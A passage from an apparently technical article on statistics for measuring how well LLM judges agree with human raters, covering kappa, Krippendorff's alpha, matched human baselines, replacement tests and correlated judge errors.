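With three evaluators, $P_i$ is 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one, since only one of the three pairs of evaluators agrees. $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all comparisons. For $P_e$, Fleiss pools all the verdicts, calculates each option's share $p_c$, and adds the squares $p_c^2$.

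A single figure for a panel can hide large differences between pairs of judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, eight judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 and a raw agreement of 73%, but Cohen's kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. The panel figures imply a $P_e$ of about 49%, well above the 33% that three equally popular options would give. According to the paper, the judges also differed widely in how often they called a tie, which affects both panel figures.

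Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With unordered labels and no missing verdicts, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the simulations in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), the true values of the two differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha all round to 0.60 on the balanced example above and 0.22 on the skewed one.

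For two complete sets of labels, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between agreement measures, calls them equivalent. They differ because alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, pools the evaluators' label frequencies, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two evaluators agree on 60 of 100 items, but one uses the first label 60 times and the other only 30 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.26, while Fleiss' formula gives 0.19. Cohen's kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is lower when evaluators use the labels at different rates. It therefore gives a slightly higher score than Fleiss' kappa to a judge that leans towards one model when the raters don't.

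Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can handle missing verdicts, which are normal when each rater sees a different part of the dataset. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of verdicts on every pair, so researchers have to discard any pair that is missing one. With five raters and half of all verdicts missing at random, only about 3 pairs in 100 would be complete. Zapf and colleagues found that Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in such conditions, while alpha was off by less than 1%.

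Alpha can also give partial credit for near misses. Haldar and Hockenmaier treated the MT-Bench verdicts as ordered, with a tie in the middle, so that "first" against "tie" is a smaller disagreement than "first" against "second". This suits pairwise data, where many disagreements are between a tie and a preference, but it makes alpha hard to compare with an ordinary kappa. In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal search at Bloomberg, GPT-4o scored material from 1 to 4 and matched the human score exactly 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.35 and alpha was 0.70. Most of that difference presumably comes from the partial credit, since plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 and a 1 against a 4 as equal disagreements.

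| Measure | Number of evaluators | Can verdicts be missing? | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Two, or averaged over a panel's pairings | Yes | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes, if each pair has at least two | Yes |

### How often a panel matches its own majority

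Some papers use a different statistic for panels, the share of the panel that chose the majority label, averaged over all pairs. If two of three raters choose the first response, that pair scores 67%. This majority-match figure is easy to understand, but it is much higher than the ordinary agreement rate because each evaluator in the majority is compared with a label they helped decide.

Coin flips show how much better. Three evaluators choosing at random between two options are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so their expected score is

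$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$$

With five evaluators, the chance of a 5–0 vote is 2/32, of a 4–1 vote 10/32, and of a 3–2 vote 20/32:

$$\tfrac{2}{32}\times 1 + \tfrac{10}{32}\times\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{20}{32}\times\tfrac{3}{5} \approx 69\%$$

If a tie is a third, equally likely option, three evaluators all agree 1/9 of the time, exactly two agree 6/9 of the time, and all three differ 2/9 of the time. If the last case counts as one third, the expected score is 63%. The same calculation for five evaluators gives 56%.

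| | Two options | Three equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| Three evaluators | 75% | 63% |
| Five evaluators | 69% | 56% |

A majority match of 78% is therefore barely above chance for a panel of three choosing between two options, but much further above chance for a panel of five. Panel size also affects the figure when the evaluators are competent. Suppose every pair has a better response, and each evaluator independently picks it 80% of the time. The majority match would be 84% for a panel of three and 81% for a panel of five. Any two evaluators would agree on 68% of pairs whatever the panel size, so the average agreement over all pairings of evaluators is safer to compare across panels.

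The difference matters because panels of people and panels of models often differ in size. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), for example, used three human raters and five model judges. With three evaluators and two options, a majority match of $M$ corresponds to an average agreement of $2M - 1$ between two evaluators, so 80% becomes 60%. No such formula exists for five evaluators, because different mixtures of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes can produce the same majority match but different agreement between evaluators.

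### High agreement with most of the errors missed

A judge can match people's majority label very often and still be useless for a task where the cases that matter are rare. Tang and Qu (2026) tested models on such a task in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Benchmark builders test language models with minimal pairs, each made up of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. The builders need to find the faulty pairs, where native speakers disagree with them about which sentence is acceptable.

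The study used 348 sentence pairs from BLiMP, an English benchmark. For each pair, about 20 crowd workers had chosen the more natural sentence. On 19 pairs, at most half of them chose the intended one. Tang and Qu counted these as the pairs to find, but noted that some may reflect dialect differences rather than mistakes. They shuffled the raters 1,000 times, formed panels from the first rater, the first three and the first five, and compared each panel with the majority of the remaining 14 to 16. They also had three models choose a sentence from each pair and compared those choices with the same held-out majority.

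| Evaluator | Matches held-out majority | Share of faulty pairs found | Share of flagged pairs that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 9% | 36% |

Each model has a higher agreement figure than a panel of five people. But an evaluator that always picked the intended sentence would also match the majority on about 95% of pairs, and it would find no faulty pairs. One person found at least twice as many faulty pairs as any of the models, but also raised many false alarms. F1, which combines the last two columns into one score, was 0.24 for one person, 0.15 to 0.22 for the three models, and 0.37 for five people.

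These figures are rough because they are based on only 19 faulty pairs. On a larger set of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the gap was much smaller: the models found 38–46% of the faulty pairs and one person found 50%. On that set, the models agreed with the majority less often than five people did. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models found more faulty pairs in both languages, but they also flagged many more good ones.

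The LLM judges' false alarms weren't random either. On pairs that people accepted, ten open language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower if Gemini's separate ratings had flagged the pair. Deleting everything Gemini flagged would raise the ten models' average score by 5.6 points, partly because it would remove valid questions that those models get wrong. No agreement coefficient would reveal this effect, because the effect depends on which pairs people and the judge disagree about.

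### What to report together

The most useful thing to publish is a table of how often each combination of verdicts occurred, with the rater and the judge each choosing X, Y or a tie. Readers can calculate the agreement rate, kappa, PABAK and AC1 from its nine cells, with or without ties. A second table, arranged by the position of the chosen response, would show whether both evaluators favour the first response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) takes a more common approach and reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, because safety labels are often so skewed that a low kappa could mean either real inconsistency or a rare label.

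Each coefficient also needs a margin of error, and skew makes it wider. With 100 pairs, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.16 for the balanced example and ±0.24 for the skewed one. Zapf and colleagues found that formula-based intervals for Fleiss' kappa were unreliable, and they recommend bootstrapping instead. Bootstrapping means redrawing the pairs at random with replacement many times, recalculating the coefficient each time, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Zapf and colleagues also advise caution with fixed cut-offs, such as the convention that anything above 0.6 is "substantial". Both examples have 80% agreement, but the balanced one is right at that cut-off and the skewed one is far below it.

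For panels, the report should give the number of evaluators per pair and keep the judge's agreement with raters separate from the raters' agreement with each other. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, warns against including the judge in the panel and reporting a single alpha. If three raters agree with each other on 80% of pairs and the judge agrees with each of them on 60%, the mixed panel's average is 70%, which describes neither the raters' agreement with each other nor the judge's agreement with them. When the purpose is to catch something rare, Tang and Qu recommend reporting the share of those cases that the judge found. The validation set needs to contain enough of these cases to calculate that share. If 5% of pairs are faulty, a set of 200 contains about ten.

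## Choosing the human baseline

Papers usually compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A higher figure for the judge doesn't show that it evaluates better than a person, because a judge can get one by giving the answer that most people would give. If researchers score the judge against a majority label, it can get a higher figure while being exactly as good as an ordinary rater.

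### The advantage of siding with the majority

Take a pair on which a randomly drawn rater picks the more popular response with probability $p$, with no ties allowed. Two raters agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A judge that always picks the popular response agrees with a random rater with probability $p$. Its lead is therefore

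$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

The judge's lead is zero if everyone agrees ($p = 1$) or opinion is evenly split ($p = 1/2$), and positive in between. It peaks at 12.5 points when three quarters of raters prefer the same response. Two raters then agree with each other 62.5% of the time, and the judge agrees with a rater 75% of the time. The judge scores higher because it always picks the majority's choice, while either of the two raters might not.

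Over a whole dataset, the judge's lead depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose human–human agreement is 81%, as on MT-Bench. If all the disagreement comes from coin-flip pairs, 38% of pairs are coin flips and people are unanimous on the other 62%. The judge matches a rater on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the coin flips, so it also scores 81%. If every pair has the same $p$ instead, solving $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.81$ gives $p \approx 0.89$, so the judge scores 89%. Any other spread gives a score between these two.

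GPT-4's 85% from 2023 falls in the middle of this range. If disagreement was spread evenly across pairs, GPT-4 would have reached 85% by picking the popular response on about 94% of them, compared with 89% for a single rater. If it was all on pairs where people were equally likely to choose either response, no judge could have scored above 81%. The extra four points could then easily come from differences between the votes used to calculate human–human and GPT-4–human agreement. Only pairs with votes from at least two people count towards human–human agreement, and leaving out ties removes different pairs from each figure.

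Even a real lead of this kind shows only that the judge predicts raters' choices, including their mistakes, better than another rater does.

### Scoring against a majority label

Many studies score the judge against a panel's majority label, which is easier to match than an individual vote because it contains fewer slips and personal quirks. An ordinary rater would also do better against a majority label than against another individual, so the judge should be compared with a human baseline measured the same way. To get this baseline, researchers hold out one rater, score that person against the majority label of the others, and repeat this for every rater.

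The table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes two options, independent raters, and disagreement spread evenly over the pairs.

| Two raters agree | One more rater matches the majority of three others | Judge that always picks the popular response matches one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 72% |
| 70% | 76% | 82% |
| 81% | 87% | 89% |
| 90% | 94% | 95% |

If raters agree with each other 81% of the time, a judge that behaves just like one more rater can score 87% against the majority of three. The six-point difference does not mean the judge is better than a rater. The figures in both right-hand columns are upper limits, and they fall to the level of the left-hand column if disagreement is concentrated on pairs where each rater is equally likely to choose either response.

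### What current judges score

Several recent studies make this comparison, but they don't all score the judge against the same thing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected three ratings for each of 400 pairs of responses by AI caregivers for people with dementia. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI systems. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used GPT-4o to compare a model's answers before and after a philosophical challenge and decide whether the model had given in. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) is about grading answers as correct or incorrect, not pairwise comparison. The table also includes the GDPval grader of Patwardhan and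 colleagues.

| Study | Judge scored against | Judge's agreement | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamberger and colleagues | Majority label | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Song and colleagues | Majority label | 81.3% (kappa 0.64) | Kappa 0.52 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Individual experts | 68% | 58% |
| Au and Noronha | Individual raters | 77.6% | 70.0% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Individual experts | 65.7% | 70.8% |
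| *PersonalAI 2.0* | Majority label | 91–98% | Alpha 0.86 or higher |

The judge's largest lead over the human baseline is 16 points, in the persuasion study. But the human majority in that study averaged 65.2% of the votes, so a typical participant voted with it 65.2% of the time. Nearly 60 people rated each pair, so each person's own vote barely affects the majority label, and 65.2% is close to a matched baseline. Using it reduces the judge's lead to about seven points. With only 50 pairs, the judge's 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the remaining lead could be due to chance.

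In the dementia-care study, the judge matched the raters' majority about as well as one more rater might have, even though its kappa of 0.64 against the majority is higher than the raters' 0.52 with each other. With two evenly used labels, a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to 76% agreement. A fourth rater just like the other three could then match their majority on up to 82% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.64.

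Au and Noronha's two figures come from different sets of items. The judge's 77.6% covers 152 items, but two people rated only 30 of them. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two raters and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a rater, which is hardly a difference with so few items. When partly giving in and completely giving in count as separate verdicts, agreement is higher between the raters (66.7%) than for the judge (61.8%).

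*The Alien Space of Science* concludes that its judge tracks expert consensus more closely than a typical rater does. This may be true, since the judge matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% agreement (54% to 80%) includes the experts' own 58%.

The GDPval grader was scored against individual experts, so the experts' 70.8% is a fair baseline for whether it could stand in for one more expert. It falls about five points short. A grader that always sided with the majority of experts might reach about 82%, so there is a lot more room for improvement than the five-point gap suggests. (This is approximate because of how GDPval scores ties.)

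*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US Federal Reserve, shows how pooling judgments affects agreement within one dataset. People and three models classified the same 240 items. The human consensus matched the models' majority classification on 79–81% of items. Agreement between individual people and individual models was much lower, about the same as the 67–68% between two people.

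When human raters agree strongly, an LLM judge has little room to exceed the human baseline. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two raters picked the same answer on 110 of 120 pairs (92%), and the LLM judges fell short of that rate. The raters compared answers side by side while the judges mostly scored them separately, which may have put the judges at a disadvantage.

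Across these results and the 79–85% agreement that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, current judges agree with people on roughly 65–85% of pairwise preferences. Agreement can be well above 90% when judges grade correctness. Much of this variation seems to come from the task, because judges mostly reach high agreement with people where people also agree with each other.

### The pairs that people dispute

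An overall agreement figure mixes easy pairs with disputed ones, so *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2025) recommends grouping items by how much the raters agree and reporting the judge's agreement for each group. The paper also found that on disputed items, a judge can agree with the majority label more than the raters agree with each other.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* combines this sorting with a matched human baseline. The study re-analyses three software engineering datasets in which people rated items on five-point scales rather than choosing between pairs. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program), and nine rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. A code summary had high consensus if all three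 raters gave it the same score, partial consensus if only two did, and low consensus if all three scores differed.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, giving partial credit for near misses. The table shows results over all items for a held-out rater, then for the best judge from each original study, and then for three newer models. The best original judges were GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

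| What was rated | Held-out rater | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

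Every judge scores below the held-out rater in every row, although the difference is not statistically significant for Mistral Large. The choice of baseline matters for readability, for example, where Mistral Large's 0.28 against the pooled score had looked slightly better than human agreement because the nine raters' alpha with each other was only 0.23.

Surprisingly, the newer models don't consistently improve on the old ones. The comparison favours the old judges somewhat, because the original studies chose each of them as the best of several on the same data, and the new models had to use the same prompts. That might explain a few of the losses, but it would hardly close a gap of 0.25 to the held-out rater.

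On disputed items, the judges seem to do much better than human raters. For code summaries with low consensus on content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled score was 0.41–0.45, while a held-out rater's was close to 0. The rater's alpha minus the judge's was −0.43 in both programming languages. A matched baseline doesn't remove this lead, which is probably caused by the double dipping described earlier.

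To test this, the researchers held out one of the three raters, called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as they would score a model. The held-out rater also seemed to beat the panel, with gaps of −0.48 for Java and −0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's gaps were −0.26 and −0.30. Sorting the summaries this way therefore gave an ordinary rater a larger apparent lead than it gave the model.

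Because each commit message had six raters, the researchers could also use a split-panel control. Three raters determined which messages counted as disputed, and the other three supplied the pooled score and the human baseline. The researchers averaged the result over all 20 ways of choosing the first group. On disputed messages, when scoring how well a message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled score, compared with 0.40 among the raters. GPT-4's lead fell to 0.06 when the baseline was a held-out rater, who had an alpha of 0.57, and to 0.03 with the split panel. Neither lead is distinguishable from zero. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters without pooling.

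Disputed items made up 45–50% of the commit messages, too many to ignore. The selection effect will also occur in pairwise comparisons, because it comes from the sorting rather than the rating scale, but the exact gaps will differ. Splitting the panel in this design requires at least six raters per pair, and few pairwise datasets have that many.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A matched baseline gives two figures to compare, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* adds a rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough. Suppose three people rate each pair, and the researchers hold out one of them, Anna. On each pair, they calculate the share of the other two raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with Anna. Whichever of the two has the higher share gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.

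Let $\rho_f$ be the share of pairs on which the judge gets a point, and $\rho_h$ the share on which Anna does. The judge beats Anna if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

The procedure then repeats this with each of the other raters held out and corrects for running several tests. A judge that beats at least half of the raters passes.

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the cost of human work. The paper sets it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore beat an expert even if the share of pairs on which the expert gets a point is nearly 20 percentage points higher. A judge that passes is good enough for its price, but may still be worse than an expert.

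The researchers tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which has pairwise comparisons of chatbot conversations. With a plain prompt, no model beat even one of the three experts there, and adding more pairs didn't help the best model. Results also varied within the task of scoring images of skin lesions, where all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

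The paper's average advantage probability, which is the average of $\rho_f$ over all held-out raters, can make a judge look better than it is, because the judge gets a point whenever it gives the same verdict as the held-out rater. GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench despite an average of 0.77. The experts agreed on 66% of verdicts, so one more expert of the same kind would get those points and at least half of the rest, for a score of 0.83 or more.

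Bamberger and colleagues report an advantage of 0.841 for their judge of persuasive arguments. People agreed with each other on 56% of those pairs, so another participant would have scored about 0.78. By a similar calculation, a coin flip would have scored about 0.67. The judge still scores higher than both, but by much less than "84.1% of the time" suggests.

The highest possible advantage is 1, and the paper proves that a judge can reach it by always giving the majority label. The test therefore rewards siding with the majority, just as a plain agreement rate does.

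It also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, which shares several authors with the original test, removed this requirement. Their procedure draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one of them at random with the judge's, and compares the alpha of the mixed panel, $R_m$, with the alpha of the all-human panel, $R_h$. It then repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

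$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

This lets the judge increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning prompts, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the human alpha was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. No judge passed on a dataset about persuasion, where the human alpha was 0.31 and no mixed panel had an alpha above 0.18.

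One image-labelling dataset had gold labels, so the researchers could check whether passing the test was related to accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, but only for a task with a clear right answer on which people are 94% accurate. The test can't detect mistakes that judges and raters share, which are probably more common in open-ended comparisons.

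The test also becomes too lenient when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold, as do Bamberger and colleagues' persuasion data, at 0.118. If people agree this little, a developer probably needs better instructions or different raters before a replacement test is worth running.

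### Whether disagreement is noise

How to interpret any of these baselines depends on why raters disagree. If they disagree mostly because of haste and misreading, the majority label is closer to the truth than any single vote, and a judge that matches it more often than people do is a better evaluator. But if raters disagree because they want different things, there may be no single right verdict, and the verdicts of a judge that always matches the majority don't reflect the other raters' preferences.

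*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* leans towards the second view and uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating the pooled score as the one correct answer. Yet the paper's summary measure, Human-Ceiling Agreement, fits the first view better. It puts each judge on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement between people, and it gives more weight to items on which people agree. With three raters and all five scores equally common overall, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get about 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. Disputed messages about the reason for a change made up half of the items but got only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense if the disputed ratings are mostly noise, but if the disputes are real, it gives the least weight to the items on which the judge has to agree with some raters over others.

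Omar and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the purpose. Training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so the part of the verdict that people share is what matters. For research on how people's views differ, they suggest a stricter version of the test, in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement too much.

They also suggest running the test separately for each group of raters, and their example shows why a pooled result can mislead. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the raters came from the whole pool. The researchers also split the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B, the smallest of the four, passed in every group. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with Latinx raters. With 13 groups, a single failure could be due to chance, but chance is a less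 likely explanation when three models fail in the same group.

The problem Guerdan and colleagues raise, that a single vote can't record more than one defensible verdict, can also rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs have a clear winner and that either response is a reasonable choice on the other 40. Forced to choose, all the raters pick the shorter response on those 40. A judge that gets all 60 clear pairs right but picks the longer response on the rest agrees with the raters 60% of the time. Another judge gets ten of the clear pairs wrong but picks the shorter response on the other 40, so it agrees 90% of the time. The first judge scores much lower, even though no rater would object to any of its verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues propose having raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which would give the first judge 100% and the second 90%.

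In most datasets, disagreement probably comes from both noise and real differences between raters, and researchers can estimate how much comes from each. If the same people rate the same pairs again a few weeks later, careless mistakes should mostly change, while real preferences should stay the same. Researchers can also check whether disagreement follows group lines, as it does between Narayanan's experts and crowd workers, because that kind of disagreement isn't just noise. A third method is to give the raters more information. If two people disagree only because they imagined different users, telling them who the user is should make their verdicts agree, while disagreement caused by carelessness would remain.

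## Testing whether added information helps

Researchers can test the effect of a piece of information by collecting verdicts on the same pairs with and without it and comparing the agreement rates. A higher rate doesn't prove that the information helped, because agreement can rise a lot without anyone judging better.

### Why agreement rises

Suppose two raters each pick the right response on 70% of pairs, with no ties and independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

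$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If both of them get evidence that makes each right 90% of the time, such as a reliable source to check facts against, agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because they make fewer mistakes.

Suppose the two raters instead get a cue, such as a note saying which response someone else preferred, and the cue is right on 70% of pairs. If both always follow it, they agree on every pair but are right on only 70%. Partial reliance is harder to spot. If each rater follows the cue on a random 75% of pairs and judges the rest alone, both follow it on about 56% of pairs. They agree on all of those and on 58% of the others, or 82% overall. This matches the agreement rate with the evidence, but accuracy stays at 70%.

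Information can also make the question clearer. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of inflation, and one response suits a beginner while the other suits an economist. Raters who don't know who is asking each imagine one of these readers at random, and 90% of the time they pick the response that suits the reader they imagined. Any two raters agree on only half of such pairs. Once they learn that the reader is a beginner, they agree on 82%. They agree more because they are now judging for the same reader, though they are no more skilled than before.

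The same information can work in more than one of these ways. A reference answer is evidence if the evaluator checks the reasoning against it, but a cue if the evaluator just looks for the response with the same final number.

Peer review by language models offers a real case of what looks like a shared cue. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared human reviewers' scores with those of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after the models read each other's reviews, but didn't match the human ratings any better.

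### Judges share errors without any cue

The 58% above holds only if the errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for LLM judges. The August 2026 Amazon Science article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a case where eight of ten judges rate a passage as relevant to a question. If those eight share a prompt template, a model family or overlapping training, they may all be making the same mistake.

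Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with a formula from survey statistics. Let $k$ be the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

A panel of nine judges is equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if their errors are identical. Kohli ran nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 RewardBench pairs in random order. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

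The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of those pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent judges of the same quality. (Finding out which judge is best requires gold labels, so a developer without them can't simply switch to it.)

Even unanimous verdicts were wrong more often than independent errors would predict. On another task, nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, when the expected rate was about 0.02%. Some of the items were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

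Using judges from different developers hardly helped. On the sentence task, the average error correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even if they came from different providers.

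People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimates, treating raters as interchangeable, that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In Mueller's peer-review data, eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the reviewers'. Yet a single model agreed with a human reviewer as well as another human did. A judge can therefore match a human in one-to-one agreement and still add little to a panel of other judges.

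A made-up example shows why a bigger panel doesn't fix this. Suppose 20% of pairs fool every judge, and each judge is right on 87.5% of the rest, with independent errors there. One judge is right on 70% of all pairs. A majority vote of nine judges is right on about 80%, and so is a majority vote of a thousand. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), the paper behind the Amazon article, proves a more general version. Under some forms of dependence, a vote that treats the judges as independent keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges join, even though every judge is better than chance.

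Their remedy is to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, along with how reliable each judge is, and to discount redundant votes. The method learns this from the votes themselves and needs no human labels. The researchers tested it with ten judges on three tasks with yes-or-no answers:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted by estimated reliability | Shared errors modelled |
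|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The figures are accuracies, and the last column gives the better of two versions of the method. The article's "9% to 14%" improvement over the weighted vote is relative and amounts to 7 to 10 percentage points.

Kohli had much less success with other ways of combining votes. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, and one that accounted for correlations helped on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority elsewhere. The two papers used different methods and tasks, so they don't directly conflict. The Amazon panel also included three Claude models, three Llamas, two OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models, which probably left more redundancy to discount. Neither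 paper shows that the Amazon method works on pairwise comparisons.

If judges agree with each other more after a prompt change, such as added information, they may just be making more of the same mistakes. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step on the sentence task, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, while the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

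### Giving the information to one side at a time

Raters and the judge can each have the added information or lack it, which makes four combinations. Two sets of human verdicts and two sets of judge verdicts are enough to test them all. One group of raters sees the information and another doesn't, the judge runs with and without it, and researchers compare each human set with each judge set.

The table gives judge–human agreement in each cell for the three examples above. It assumes that the judge is exactly as good as a rater, that both respond to the information in the same way, and that their errors are otherwise independent.

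| Who has the information | Evidence (70% to 90% accurate) | Cue (70% accurate, followed blindly) | Description of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Raters only | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Judge only | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Both | 82% | 100% | 82% |

Comparing the top and bottom rows gives the total effect, and the middle rows help separate the possible explanations for it. Evidence makes an informed judge agree more even with raters who never saw it, because the judge is right more often and those raters are usually right too. A cue that is no more accurate than the judge doesn't raise agreement with raters who didn't see it. If the rise appears only in the bottom row, better accuracy is probably not the reason.

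The change in agreement from "raters only" to "both" measures how much the judge's missing information lowered its score. When only the raters have the evidence, they agree with each other on 82% of pairs and with the judge on 66%. This 16-point difference disappears when the judge gets the same evidence, so the "raters only" score penalises the judge for lacking information rather than for poor judgment. This condition is common in practice, for instance whenever researchers score a judge against Chatbot Arena users, who know what they wanted.

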